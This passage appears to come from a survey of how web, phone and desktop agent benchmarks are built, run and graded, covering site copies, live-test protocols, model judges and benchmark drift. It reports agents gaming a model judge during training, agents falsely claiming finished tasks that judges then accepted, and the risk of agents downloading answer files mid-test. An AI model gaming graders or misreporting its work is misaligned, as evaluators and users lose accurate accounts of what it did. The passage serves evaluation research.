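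Evaluators who report a REAL score should say which version of the task set they used. AGI Inc's software kit contains two versions and uses the first by default. WebAnything reports results on a "full set" of 102 tasks, ten fewer than Garg and colleagues describe.

*WebHarbor* covers far more of the web, with 153 sites and 3,518 tasks. Its 57 contributors worked on it for five months. For each site, they listed the pages, records and changes that its tasks needed, and a coding agent built only those parts. The agent then attempted the tasks and added whatever was missing each time it got stuck. Human reviewers compared the result with the original site in two or three rounds of one to two hours.

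About a third of the tasks require the agent to log in with a username and password given in the instruction. In one, it must log in to the copy of Airbnb, compare two saved cabins, book the first for two guests and report the confirmation code. The checker compares the database before and after the run and rejects changes the task did not call for, so it should catch an agent that books the wrong cabin before the right one.

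A copy may omit or simplify pages whose functions the tasks do not need. Interactive maps and live tickers, for example, are approximations or still pictures.

WebHarbor also provides the most direct evidence on whether scores on copied sites also hold on the live ones. The team compared four agents on the live WebVoyager sites and on its copies of them.

| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Difference |
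|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

The four agents rank in the same order in both columns. That would happen by chance once in 24 times, so it is encouraging but not conclusive. The gaps between the agents differ, however. Orchard-4B leads GPT-5.1 by 18.2 points on the live sites but by only 3.8 on the copies, so a developer who saw only the copies might well treat the two as equal.

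The team attributes the higher scores on the copies to the absence of outdated tasks and blocked pages. Outdated tasks are a plausible cause, since the team found that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were outdated. Blocked pages are unlikely to explain much of Qwen3-VL-4B's 10-point gain, because the paper reports the same live score for that model in a comparison that excludes invalid attempts, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA. Another possible explanation is that the copies are easier than the live sites.

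The method of checking whether an agent succeeded can matter as much as the copy. WebHarbor tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 through the graphical interface on a separate set of 306 tasks. When scripts checked the results, GPT-5.5 passed 26.9% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 passed 26.4%. When an AI agent judged them instead, the figures were 27.4% and 37.9%. The gap between the models grew from half a point to more than ten points, even though the team had kept only tasks on which the two methods mostly agreed.

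### Copying without human builders

*WebAnything* removes the human work on each site. One AI agent explores the real site, saves its page structures and images, and records the screen before and after each action. It then writes a local version. A second agent, which cannot edit the code, tests a frozen copy of this version against the saved evidence and either sends defects back for repair or requests another look at the real site. The system produced 244 sites. For the 84 with cost records, model calls cost at least $2.63 per site on average.

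The team compared how closely WebAnything and WebHarbor reproduced 14 pages from five sites. WebAnything's copies were closer to saved versions of the original pages on all three automatic measures. One of these, SSIM, compares the structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. WebAnything scored 0.79 on it and WebHarbor 0.63. Three people who did not know which system had made each copy judged WebAnything's closer on 12 pages and rated the remaining two pages as ties. Some of the saved originals had loaded badly, but WebAnything still scored higher on SSIM when those pages were excluded.

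WebHarbor's copies did better on function, passing 23 of 30 planned tests of features such as searching, filling in forms and saving changes, while WebAnything's passed 19. The four-test difference could be chance, but WebAnything's large visual lead clearly did not carry over to function. Of WebAnything's 11 unsuccessful tests, one ran and failed. The other ten could not run because the copy lacked the function or something blocked the test.

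An agent completed each of WebAnything's 12,984 accepted tasks and an evaluator confirmed the result, which is evidence that the tasks can be solved. But the system writes its tasks from the functions that a copy already has, so functions missing from the copy are never tested. The team does not compare agents' scores on these tasks with their scores on the original sites.

### Fixed collections and simulated services

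Agents that search the web or call tools do not need copied pages, because they use only the service's responses. BrowseComp, for example, consists of short questions whose answers take persistent searching to find. *CAFE* (2026) points out that BrowseComp's live search service reflects realistic browsing but limits controlled comparison, because the results can change between tests. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces that service with a fixed document collection and a search program that runs locally. It has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, according to *CORE* (2026). People verified the documents that support each answer, and the collection also includes "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not settle the question.

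This copy can respond to any search. If the best page on the web is not in the collection, the search program returns the closest documents it has, and the agent gets no sign that something is missing. A good line of research may therefore fail because it depends on a page that was not collected, much as a valid click can fail on a recorded log.

Copying lets evaluators change one part of a system at a time. *BrowseComp-Plus* paired different search programs with different agents and found that better search programs raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches. These experiments measure how much each part contributes, but not whether scores match those on the live web.

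The collection may also make searching too easy, because its builders assembled it around the questions, with about 121 documents for each. *CORE* describes a harder version that moves the questions to a general web collection of about 553 million documents, roughly 5,500 times as many. A much lower score on the large collection would suggest that the small one makes searching easier, although the large one may also lack some of the evidence.

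For tools, the problem was that the originals stopped working. ToolBench tests whether language models can use APIs, and it sent their calls to live services that other companies ran. When such a service closes or changes its access rules, a correct call fails, and the score falls although the agent is the same. *StableToolBench* (2024) puts its own server between the agent and the services:

1. The server looks for a saved response to the same call, identified by category, tool, API name and arguments.
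2. If there is none, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API is unavailable, a simulator produces a response.
4. The server saves any new response for the next agent.

Suppose the server has saved hotel prices for 30 October and an agent requests one for 31 October. If the real service has closed, the simulator generates a price and returns it to every later agent that makes the same call. This makes the test repeatable, but the price may be wrong or conflict with a saved response showing that the hotel is full. Two laboratories may also have different saved responses because their agents made different calls, so they should start from the same saved set and publish any additions.

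*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trains a model to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs. It checks the model by comparing the share of tasks solved and the completeness of the answers in the real and simulated environments. Most website copies lack a test of this kind. But equal averages would not show that the same tasks succeed in both environments, as MobiBench's totals demonstrated. StableToolBench remains in use, for example in *ParaTool* (2026).

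### What automation does not settle

Automatic copying makes it easier to cover many sites, and covering too few was the main weakness of WebArena and REAL. The evidence so far does not show that it frees evaluators from choosing between realism and control, partly because coding agents are poor judges of their own copies. In WebAnything's records, the builder's own checks passed in 219 reports, but the independent agent failed 139 of those, 39 of them with concrete evidence of a defect. On one site, a cookie banner covered 11 links that the agent tried to open. WebHarbor's reviewers similarly found visual defects in 13 of the 26 sites in a pilot study, and broken or shallow functions in 14.

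The number of sites is also a poor guide to quality. WebAnything counts any site whose homepage responded, and two of its 244 sites, Cohere and United Airlines, had blank homepages.

Copies can also be too easy in ways that comparing screenshots would not reveal. A copied hotel site may contain only the hotel the task asks for, put it at the top of the results, or state the answer in its title. WebHarbor's instructions to coding agents list such leaks and require one to three correct items per task, plus at least five that fail exactly one condition, such as the price limit. This rule is sensible, but with only five near misses, an agent picking randomly from these items would still be right 17% to 38% of the time. It would rarely be right on a real booking site with hundreds of hotels.

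Evaluators can look for shortcuts by running an agent that always opens the first result, or one that answers without browsing. They can also easily check how many actions successful attempts took. In one WebAnything collection of 6,172 tasks, agents passed four with no actions and 38 with a single action, so trivially short tasks were rare there.

Copies are also easier to control partly because they normally leave out CAPTCHAs, live price changes and pages tailored to the visitor. In WebAnything's comparison of a copied weather site with the current one, the copy showed New York, while the live site showed Hong Kong, where it had placed the visitor. A copy has to fix one location, so it cannot test how an agent copes when the site gets the visitor's location wrong. Copyright may also limit control, because if a laboratory cannot legally share its copy, others cannot repeat the test.

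Finally, a copied site becomes outdated. Tasks involving dates can fail within weeks, because a page's scripts may read the computer's clock and reject a check-in date that has passed. REAL locks its dates for this reason, and WebHarbor's instructions call for a fixed reference date when a task depends on one. Fixing the date keeps the tasks working, but the copy still falls behind the live site. Benchmarks with several historical versions of a site, such as TimeWarp, can show how much an agent's score depends on the version.

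*WebAnything* does not evaluate how its copies age, but its spot checks suggest that this would be hard to measure. The team chose 12 current pages on five sites to compare with existing copies, but could not compare eight of them because the live sites blocked the visit or showed a public or login page instead. One copy of Coursera's homepage showed an older design.

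## Running agents on live websites and apps

A live test runs on the current site, so it avoids outdated copies. Because the evaluator controls little of that site, the value of the result depends heavily on what they decide before the first run and save during testing.

### A protocol for live tests

WebVoyager illustrates what goes wrong without agreed rules. Akkil and colleagues had two people audit all 643 of its tasks, which cover 15 websites, and found 11 shortcomings. Some came from the wording of the tasks, and others from differences in how research teams ran and graded them. Their revised version, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks and rules for running them.

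The instruction should name the website the agent must use. One WebVoyager task asks for a vegetarian lasagna recipe with zucchini and a rating of at least four stars. The agent starts on a recipe site but can leave it, so an agent that can't use the site's filters may search Google instead. A revised version of the instruction names Allrecipes, and a recipe from anywhere else counts as a failure.

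A program should fill in a task's dates on the day of the test. Emergence WebVoyager stores a search for a hotel in Bali as a template, with arrival 20 days after the test and departure 24 days after it. On 30 April 2025, the task is to find a hotel from 20 to 24 May. The task stays possible and about equally hard whenever anyone runs it. Its difficulty still varies to some extent, because the agent may have to turn the calendar to the next month on 30 April but not on 5 May. Evaluators who want to compare two agents should therefore run them on the same day. Times of day need similar care. For example, a search for locksmiths "open now" became a search for those open at 10 a.m.

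Every agent should run from the same country, and the evaluator should report which one. ESPN's homepage may omit ice hockey for visitors in some places, and sites in the EU must show cookie banners that visitors elsewhere may never see. Akkil and colleagues recommend using a US IP address. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on training web agents, reports that bot checks on Online-Mind2Web's sites became more frequent as one IP address sent more requests. Its evaluators therefore ran one attempt at a time on each site and waited two minutes before the next.

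Evaluators also have to decide in advance how to count CAPTCHAs and outages. Some teams that used WebVoyager treated them as failures by the agent, and others did not report what they did. Under the Emergence rules, a person may solve a CAPTCHA on a site that the task needs. The evaluator may repeat an attempt interrupted by an outage or a block, but not one that failed because the agent made a mistake or its own software crashed. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, and also reports a success rate that excludes attempts cut short by blocked pages or lost connections. Publishing the success rate both with and without such attempts seems sensible, since a user's agent will encounter CAPTCHAs too.

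Leaving tasks out can change a score by more than the difference between two agents. *Back to Basics* dropped 107 WebVoyager tasks because they were outdated, earlier teams had judged them impossible, or the site blocked the network used for testing. The same agent scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the remaining 536. The judge had marked the agent successful on 17 of the dropped tasks, so either some of them were possible or the judge was wrong. On Online-Mind2Web, where the paper dropped only 20 of 300 tasks, the score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%.

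Evaluators should not drop a task because an agent failed it. Akkil and colleagues found that one company had excluded 55 WebVoyager tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another company had made a search for a five-star cookie recipe easier by accepting 4.5 stars. Evaluators should also set the step limit in advance. Yang and colleagues list Gemini 3 Flash at 34.8% on Online-Mind2Web with 30 steps and 44.8% with 100.

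An evaluator can't undo an order on a live site, so they have to prevent it. Rewording the task from "book a room" to "find a room" reduces the risk, but an agent can still misread the task and book one. It is safer to use test accounts with no saved payment card and to block the request that the final booking button sends. An agent can still pass if it reaches that button with the right room, dates and price.

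During the run, the evaluator should save every action, screenshot and web address, the final answer and the time taken, because the page may look different a week later. Akkil and colleagues also record video so that others can check the verdicts. Saving the browser's network requests also helps, since they show which dates and filters the site actually received.

The last step is grading. In Emergence WebVoyager, each task has written criteria for success, including acceptable variations of the answer. Two researchers reviewed each task independently and agreed 95.9% of the time.

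### Three scores for one agent

OpenAI reported that its web agent Operator completed 87% of WebVoyager tasks, but Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% under the Emergence rules. Operator completed every task on Apple's site and 35% on Booking.com. These per-site figures are imprecise because each site has just 35 tasks.

Xue and colleagues found a still lower rate, 61.3%, on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They found that many of the original Mind2Web tasks no longer worked, so they kept 167 unchanged and rewrote 24. They added 34 from a smaller live benchmark and wrote 75 new ones for popular sites. A task counts as easy if a person needs up to five steps, medium if they need six to ten, and hard if they need more. Claude 3.7 scored 56.3%, and the other four agents they tested scored about 30%.

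They also built a simple agent to find out how much browsing the tasks require. It writes one Google query, opens a result, and looks for the answer there without otherwise using the site. This agent solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web, where it solved nearly half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones. So success on about half of WebVoyager's tasks is weak evidence that an agent can operate a website.

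Moving to live sites cannot explain the fall from 87% to 61%, because WebVoyager uses live sites too. The three scores come from different tasks, dates and graders. OpenAI left out an unknown number of tasks and did not disclose how it graded the rest. Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks with harder ones and barred agents from leaving for other sites. Xue and colleagues told agents not to use Google. Any of these differences could account for several percentage points. Measuring the effect of live sites would require running the same tasks with the same grader on a live site and a copy of it in the same week. WebHarbor's comparison of four agents comes closer to that.

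### Current scores on Online-Mind2Web

Scores have risen since then, but they depend on who reports them. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) gives results from December 2026 with the model GPT-6 Luna as the judge. The largest MolmoWeb 2 agent, whose weights are openly available, scored 75.3%, compared with 70.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 65.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Vendors list much higher scores. Browser Use's *online mind2web benchmark* puts the company's own cloud agent at 97% and GPT-5.4 at 93%, and notes that OpenAI did not publish its judge for the GPT-5.4 score. It also lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 86% when run inside an agent program called ABP, which is 20 points above the model's score in the MolmoWeb 2 comparison. The agent program, the judge and the date may each explain part of this gap, but the published figures do not show how much.

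Changing only the grader can make a large difference to an agent's score. Steel.dev's *online mind2web*, a list of published scores, lists the agent Navigator at 78.7% when people grade it and 64.7% when a model does. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scores 69.0% and 57.3%. Navigator therefore leads by about 10 points when people grade both agents and about 7 when a model does, but comparing its human-graded score with Gemini's model-graded score would give a lead of about 21 points.

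The choice of live benchmark matters just as much. The same MolmoWeb 2 agent scored 94.2% on WebVoyager but perfectly completed 46.0% of the complex browsing tasks in Odysseys.

### Grading from the recording

People remain the standard for judging a live attempt from its recording, but they are slow, and an agent such as Operator may leave more than 100 screenshots for one task. Xue and colleagues therefore built a model judge called WebJudge, which works in three steps:

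1. A language model reads the instruction and lists the key points. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps only those at or above a threshold.
3. The model receives the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides between success and failure.

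With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of verdicts, averaged over six agents, compared with 78.7% for the older method from WebVoyager. One reason for the difference is that WebVoyager's judge is given the agent's final answer, which may describe things that never happened, while WebJudge leaves that answer out. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the official leaderboard, likewise asks teams to submit only the agent's actions, without its commentary.

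This protects the judge from false claims, but an agent that opens the right page and then tells the user the wrong price could pass. WebJudge's instructions, which *FocusMem* (2026) reproduces, also require an agent to use the site's sort function when the task asks for the cheapest or latest item. An agent that correctly picked the cheapest of four visible rooms without sorting them might fail. When most tasks ask questions, evaluators should grade the answers separately.

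### What 85% agreement means for a score

A judge with 85% agreement gets 15% of its verdicts wrong, and the effect on the score depends on how many of those errors are false passes and how many are false failures. Suppose an agent completes 180 of 300 tasks, or 60%, and the judge gets 45 verdicts wrong. The agent would score 75% if all 45 were false passes and 45% if all were false failures.

| False passes | False failures | Reported successes | Reported rate |
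|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 225 | 75% |
| 30 | 15 | 195 | 65% |
| 15 | 30 | 165 | 55% |
| 0 | 45 | 135 | 45% |

The judge's verdicts match human verdicts 85% of the time in every row, yet the reported success rate varies by 30 points. *StructAgent* (2026) gives a real example. Its judge, modelled on WebJudge, made 7 false passes and 14 false failures on 150 attempts, so the success rate based on its verdicts was 4.7 points too low.

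A judge's two kinds of error, passing failures and failing successes, can cancel out for one agent but not for another. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of failures and wrongly fails 15% of successes, an agent with a true success rate of 30% scores 36%, and one with a true rate of 60% scores 57%. The judge's error rates can also differ between agents. Xue and colleagues publish the success rates and the agreement for each agent, so readers can calculate how many errors of each kind WebJudge made.

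| Agent, judged by o4-mini | Successes according to people | Successes according to WebJudge | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 184 | 175 | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 | 169 | 142 | 13 | 40 |
| SeeAct | 92 | 90 | 21 | 23 |

WebJudge agreed with human reviewers almost equally often on Operator (83.7%) and Claude 3.7 (82.3%), but it increased Operator's lead from 15 tasks to 33, though some of that increase may be due to chance. When WebJudge used GPT-4o as its model, its errors on Operator instead mostly counted failures as successes, and it reported a success rate of 71.8%, compared with the human reviewers' 61.3%.

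An evaluator can correct for such errors by having people grade a sample. The earlier formula for a state checker's errors also holds for a judge. Solved for the true rate *p*, with *q* as the reported rate and *α* and *β* as the rates of false passes and false failures, it becomes

*p* = (*q* − *α*) / (1 − *α* − *β*)

The sample has to come from the agent under test. With Operator's error rates (*α* = 17%, *β* = 16%), the formula would adjust Claude 3.7's reported 47% to 45%, further from the human figure of 56%.

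Training an agent on a judge's scores can make the judge's errors worse. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent using Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the agent earned higher rewards in training but did substantially worse in evaluation. It had apparently learned to get high scores from the judge without doing the tasks. A team that has trained an agent with one judge should therefore use a different judge, or people, to grade it.

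### Rules against model judges

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared automatic graders with people on a larger scale. Six experts reviewed 1,302 attempts on five benchmarks by agents built on four language models. When a second expert graded some of the same attempts, the two agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded, so even a perfect grader would be unlikely to match one expert's labels completely.

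A grader's precision is the share of its passes that are real successes, and its recall is the share of real successes that it passes. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, while a judge based on GPT-4o had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of reported to real successes, so the rules reported about a third too few successes and the GPT-4o judge about a fifth too many.

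Neither the rules nor the model judge ranked the agents entirely as the experts did. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o's agent 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's 33.3%, but Qwen's agent scored higher under both the rules (29.5% to 25.6%) and the judge (52.6% to 50.0%). These percentages are consistent with a test of 78 tasks, which would make Qwen's lead three tasks under the rules and two under the judge. The judge's 19-point overestimate for Qwen's agent is more worrying, since it overestimated GPT-4o's by only 8 points.

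Many of the judge's false passes occurred because it accepted the agent's account of what it had done. In one attempt, the agent was supposed to open the item in the second row and second column. It opened one from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge described a completed purchase.

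Judges were even worse at detecting harm. Lù and colleagues used them to check whether the agent had done anything unnecessary that could have unintended side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was correct only about 7% of the time. On a live site, where an unwanted order costs money, a person should check for side effects.

Only one of the five benchmarks, AssistantBench, uses the open web, and Lù and colleagues used just 33 of its tasks. Its rule-based grading had a precision of 25%, far below the average for rules on the other benchmarks. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about controlled sites than about live ones. AssistantBench also has problems that no grader can fix. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked a sample of failed attempts at its tasks and attributed 21.7% of them to broken tasks, with causes such as dead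 search engines and CAPTCHAs.

### Giving the judge better evidence

Some wrong verdicts occur because the judge isn't given all the evidence. *RMSWeb* (2026) re-examined the attempts that a screenshot-based judge had marked as failures. In about 42% of those wrongly marked, the proof of success was in the page's code, which the agent had read, but not in the screenshots. Such a judge puts agents that read page code at a disadvantage against agents that work only from the screen.

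Network requests help a judge check filters because they contain the filter itself, while a screenshot may show a ticked box without showing whether the site applied it. *WebRetriever* introduces NavEval, a judge that combines these requests with rules and a language model. On Online-Mind2Web, NavEval agreed with people on 97.0% of attempts by three agents, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. NavEval used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the requests may explain only part of the difference. The three agents also did not include Operator or Claude 3.7, on which WebJudge had agreed with people least.

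A judge could also leave unclear cases undecided. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes such a judge, which inspects the application before giving a verdict. On AndroidWorld, it decided 82% of attempts and got 95.1% of those right. An evaluator could send the rest to people. A judge would probably have to leave more cases undecided on live websites, because they reveal less about their state than AndroidWorld apps do.

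### Letting users set the tasks

Even in careful live benchmarks, researchers choose the tasks. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users write the tasks instead. A user sets up a Windows or Ubuntu desktop in the cloud, where they can open a website or add their own file, and types a request. Two anonymous agents carry it out on identical machines. The user watches both recordings, marks each attempt as correct or incorrect, and votes for the better agent.

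After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes on 12 agents from 1,058 users, most of them paid participants. Wang and colleagues converted the votes into Elo scores. On this scale, which comes from chess, an agent that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their comparisons.

| Agent | Elo score | Marked correct | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 416 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 507 |
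| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 533 |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 511 |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% | 110 |

Several agents ranked differently here than on OSWorld. CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click, had a reported score of 60.1% on the repaired version of OSWorld, a record at the time, but came fifth here, though it received relatively few votes. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld but below it in user votes.

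Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that users' tasks differ from those in benchmarks. Their requests were shorter and vaguer, and more of them had no single right answer. To test this, the researchers divided 1,000 requests into those that resembled OSWorld's tasks and those that did not, and recalculated the scores. UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the first group, as one would expect if its OSWorld score partly reflected practice on similar tasks.

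The other explanation is that users apply different criteria, because they watch how an agent works as well as checking the result. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. But such criteria cannot explain most of the changes, because ranking all 12 agents by the share of attempts that users marked correct gives almost the same order as the votes (rank correlation 0.96). Among the challengers to Claude Sonnet 4, CoAct-1 would rise only from fourth to third, and UI-TARS-1.5 would stay behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The clearest exception is Operator, which came fourth in the votes but sixth on correctness.

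The difference in tasks therefore seems to be the larger cause. The evidence is not conclusive, because "correct" is also the user's opinion. CoAct-1 runs code that isn't visible on screen, so a user watching the recording may have missed some of what it did. To separate the two explanations, users would need to judge results on OSWorld's own tasks.

### Apps that need a real phone

*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses physical phones to include apps that AndroidWorld leaves out, such as those that need a login or do not run on an emulator. The benchmark has 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps, 68 of which are less common and have probably appeared little in agents' training. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the 12 agents tested, completed 61.0% of the basic tasks in popular apps, 41.8% in the less common apps, and 15.0% of tasks that take a person at least 20 steps.

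An evaluator can't inspect the app's server, but a program can read the labels of the buttons and fields on the phone's screen. Wu and colleagues use these labels to define success. For example, an agent that has to pick a random avatar in the video app Bilibili passes if it taps "Change Avatar" and then "Shuffle", whatever route it took to get there. People checked all 1,080 attempts by UI-TARS-1.5 and found that the program had wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 22, an accuracy of 97.5%.

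The program's result is much better than WebJudge's, but the test favoured the program because Wu and colleagues had used attempts by UI-TARS-1.5 to write and correct its conditions. The conditions therefore already allowed for that agent's habits. The program may wrongly fail more attempts by an agent that takes a different route through an app. Checking a sample of another agent's attempts would show how often this happens.

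Resetting a real phone is harder than restoring a snapshot. After each round of tests, Wu and colleagues have an agent carry out 255 reverse tasks, such as turning off the "senior mode" that an earlier task turned on in the shopping app Pinduoduo. People judged that more than 90% of these succeeded. By Wu and colleagues' figures, about 14 failed, so the next agent would start with a few settings already changed.

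Some actions can't be undone. For example, an account can sign in for a daily reward only once a day, so the success condition for this task also accepts a screen showing that the user has already signed in. A second agent tested on that account the same day can therefore pass just by opening the page. Giving each agent its own account would prevent this, if the app allows it.

Agents on real phones also face interruptions, and if pop-ups arrive by chance, they may disrupt one agent more than another. For 310 of the tasks, Wu and colleagues therefore add interruptions at a fixed rate, with a 20% chance at each step of a pop-up, a loading screen, a repeated action or an ignored one. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 42% of these tasks with pop-ups and about 60% with each of the other interruptions. M3A, the agent from AndroidWorld, completed 41% without added interruptions and 4% with pop-ups.

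## Keeping a benchmark valid as applications change

A hotel search task can stop working as a test when the hotel closes, the site moves its date picker or the check-in date passes. These changes affect agents' scores on a live site. Scores on a recorded log or a sealed copy of the site stay the same, but they become weaker evidence of how an agent would do on current software.

### What changes and what breaks

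Most of the examples below come from OSWorld tasks that XLANG Lab had to repair. Epoch AI describes the TripAdvisor task.

| What changes | Example | What usually breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Albion Basin became unavailable for the reservation a task asked for | The task or the stored answer |
| Layout | A rearranged results page on TripAdvisor | The checker and the reference path |
| Workflow | Speedtest.net removed its option to export results as a CSV file | The task or the reference path |
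| Access | Budget.com introduced CAPTCHAs | The task or its difficulty |
| Dates | A check-in date passes | The task |

A broken checker is less obvious than an impossible task, which is fairly easy to spot because every agent fails it. One OSWorld task asks for the cheapest New York hotel for two adults next weekend, and its checker looks for page elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's code. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, an agent that finds the right hotel will get the same failing result as one that cannot search for hotels.

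Changes in difficulty are the hardest to notice, because the task, the path and the checker may all still work. For example, a date picker that now needs two more clicks can push a slow agent over its step budget and lower its score, even though nothing in the benchmark is broken.

### How quickly Mind2Web expired

About a year after Mind2Web's release, Pan and colleagues tried 780 of its tasks on the live websites and found that 96 (12%) had expired completely. Nearly two years after the release, Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks and found that 47% were either invalid or had outdated reference paths.

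These figures can't be compared directly because the two groups counted different things. If an airline moves its flight search to another menu, the recorded path is outdated but people can still do the task. Xue and colleagues would count that task as expired, but Pan and colleagues would not. Without allowing for this difference, the 47% could be mistaken for a sharp acceleration, since only about 23% of tasks would be gone after two years if 12% of the surviving tasks expired each year.

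The samples also differ, because Xue and colleagues drew theirs at random from the original dataset, while Pan and colleagues first removed every task that mentioned a specific date or time, and such tasks expire soonest. Pan and colleagues discarded another 142 tasks because the instructions were ambiguous or because they could not define waypoints for checking progress. Counting those as well would raise their figure from 12% to 31%, but some of these tasks were presumably ambiguous from the start, so 31% would not measure decay either.

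Each figure is still useful for a narrower purpose. Someone who wants to run undated Mind2Web tasks on live sites can take 12% as a rough guide to the share that stop working in a year. The 47% matters more to someone who scores agents on the recordings, because it is the share of recordings that no longer match a task and route that work today. To fit a decay curve, researchers would have to check the same tasks by the same criteria at several dates.

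### The OSWorld repairs

In July 2025, 15 months after OSWorld's first release, XLANG Lab published OSWorld-Verified, which fixed about 300 reported issues. The work took about ten people roughly two months.

| Type of issue | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed web pages | Checkers relied on the page's old structure | Check the web address instead |
| Blocked access | SeatGeek turned away automated visitors | Use Ticketek, a similar site |
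| Expired dates | Booking tasks allowed only a four-month window | Extend the window to at least eight months |
| Unclear instructions | "Resize" could mean the image or one layer of it | State which one |
| Strict checkers | Correct spreadsheets failed over a "$" sign | Ignore harmless formatting |

In one task, the agent must change the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. An empty line separates the paragraphs, and its spacing changes only if the agent selects both paragraphs together. The repaired checker accepts either result.

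Another task asks for a custom background in the code editor VS Code. The designers had marked it as impossible because the editor has no such setting, so an agent passed by giving up. Some agents set the background by installing an extension and were marked as failing. The designers had overlooked this valid solution, an error unrelated to drift. A rise in scores after the repairs can therefore reflect corrected mistakes as well as fixes for changed websites.

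XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the checkers, and rewrote instructions only when necessary, to keep old and new scores comparable. Epoch AI found that the update had changed most of the instructions as well as the checkers, and that about 10% of the instructions had changed again since. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but anyone could settle the matter by comparing the task files from different dates. Even if XLANG Lab's account is right, old and new scores may not be comparable, because a new checker can change a score as much as a new instruction can.

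The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Let *b* be the share of tasks that are broken and always fail, and *p* the agent's success rate on working tasks. Its score is then

*S* = (1 − *b*) *p*

If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, an agent that completes 70% of the working tasks scores 63%. If the maintainers repair all the broken tasks, and these are as difficult as the rest, the same agent scores 70%. It appears to have improved by 7 points although nobody changed it. Repairs also widen the gaps between agents, because stronger agents gain more. An agent that completes 90% of working tasks would gain 9 points, while one that completes 30% would gain only 3.

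Epoch AI objects that these changes make comparisons over time uncertain, and calls the practice highly unusual for a benchmark that is supposed to be fixed. The objection is sound, but the repairs can't have caused most of the progress. By Epoch AI's account, the best scores rose from under 10% to almost 70%, and repairing a tenth of the tasks could explain only about 7 points of that. However, if a model leads its predecessor by 7 points, the repairs could explain the entire lead.

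Even after the repairs, about 10% of the tasks still rely on live data, so their difficulty can change again at any time. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reviewed 57 failed attempts on OSWorld-Verified and concluded that the checkers had rejected eight correct solutions. Two more attempts failed because the tasks were broken. One task asked for the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery.

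### How frozen benchmarks age

Evaluators can avoid most of these repairs by freezing the software, but a frozen benchmark also loses validity. Its copies of sites become outdated, so an agent trained on recent pages may do worse on them than on the current sites.

Benchmark answers can also leak. OSWorld's tasks, checkers and many of its finished files are public, so they can end up in the data developers use to train models. An agent with internet access could also find them during the test, which *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* calls search-time contamination. OSWorld's virtual machines are online, and Epoch AI points out that an agent could download the exact file needed to pass a task, although it knows of no case where this happened. An evaluator who hosts all the websites can block every other address, but this is impossible on the live web because looking things up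 is part of the skill the test measures.

Finally, scores saturate, meaning they crowd together near the top and no longer separate good agents from better ones. When OSWorld-Verified appeared, the best single model in XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 43.9%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 7 August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a program that can run code as well as click, scored 90.2%. Both scores are above the human baseline of 72.36% from Xie and colleagues.

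AndroidWorld, a benchmark by Rawles and colleagues, is in a similar position. The agent AutoDevice completed 94.8% of its tasks (110 of 116), DroidRun 91.4% and FinalRun 76.7%, compared with 80.0% for the two engineers. None of the three agents could complete a task that requires watching a video and typing out the text it shows.

As agents improve, faults in the benchmark cause a growing share of their remaining failures. Suppose again that 10% of tasks are broken and always fail. An agent that completes 70% of working tasks fails 37% of all tasks, and about a quarter of those failures are broken tasks. An agent that completes 95% of working tasks fails 14.5% of all tasks, and more than two thirds of those failures are broken tasks. It would score 85.5%, about the same as the best single models now. Some faulty checkers are too lenient, so the true maximum score is uncertain. But an agent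 that scores well above 90% may be doing so partly by satisfying checkers that are wrong.

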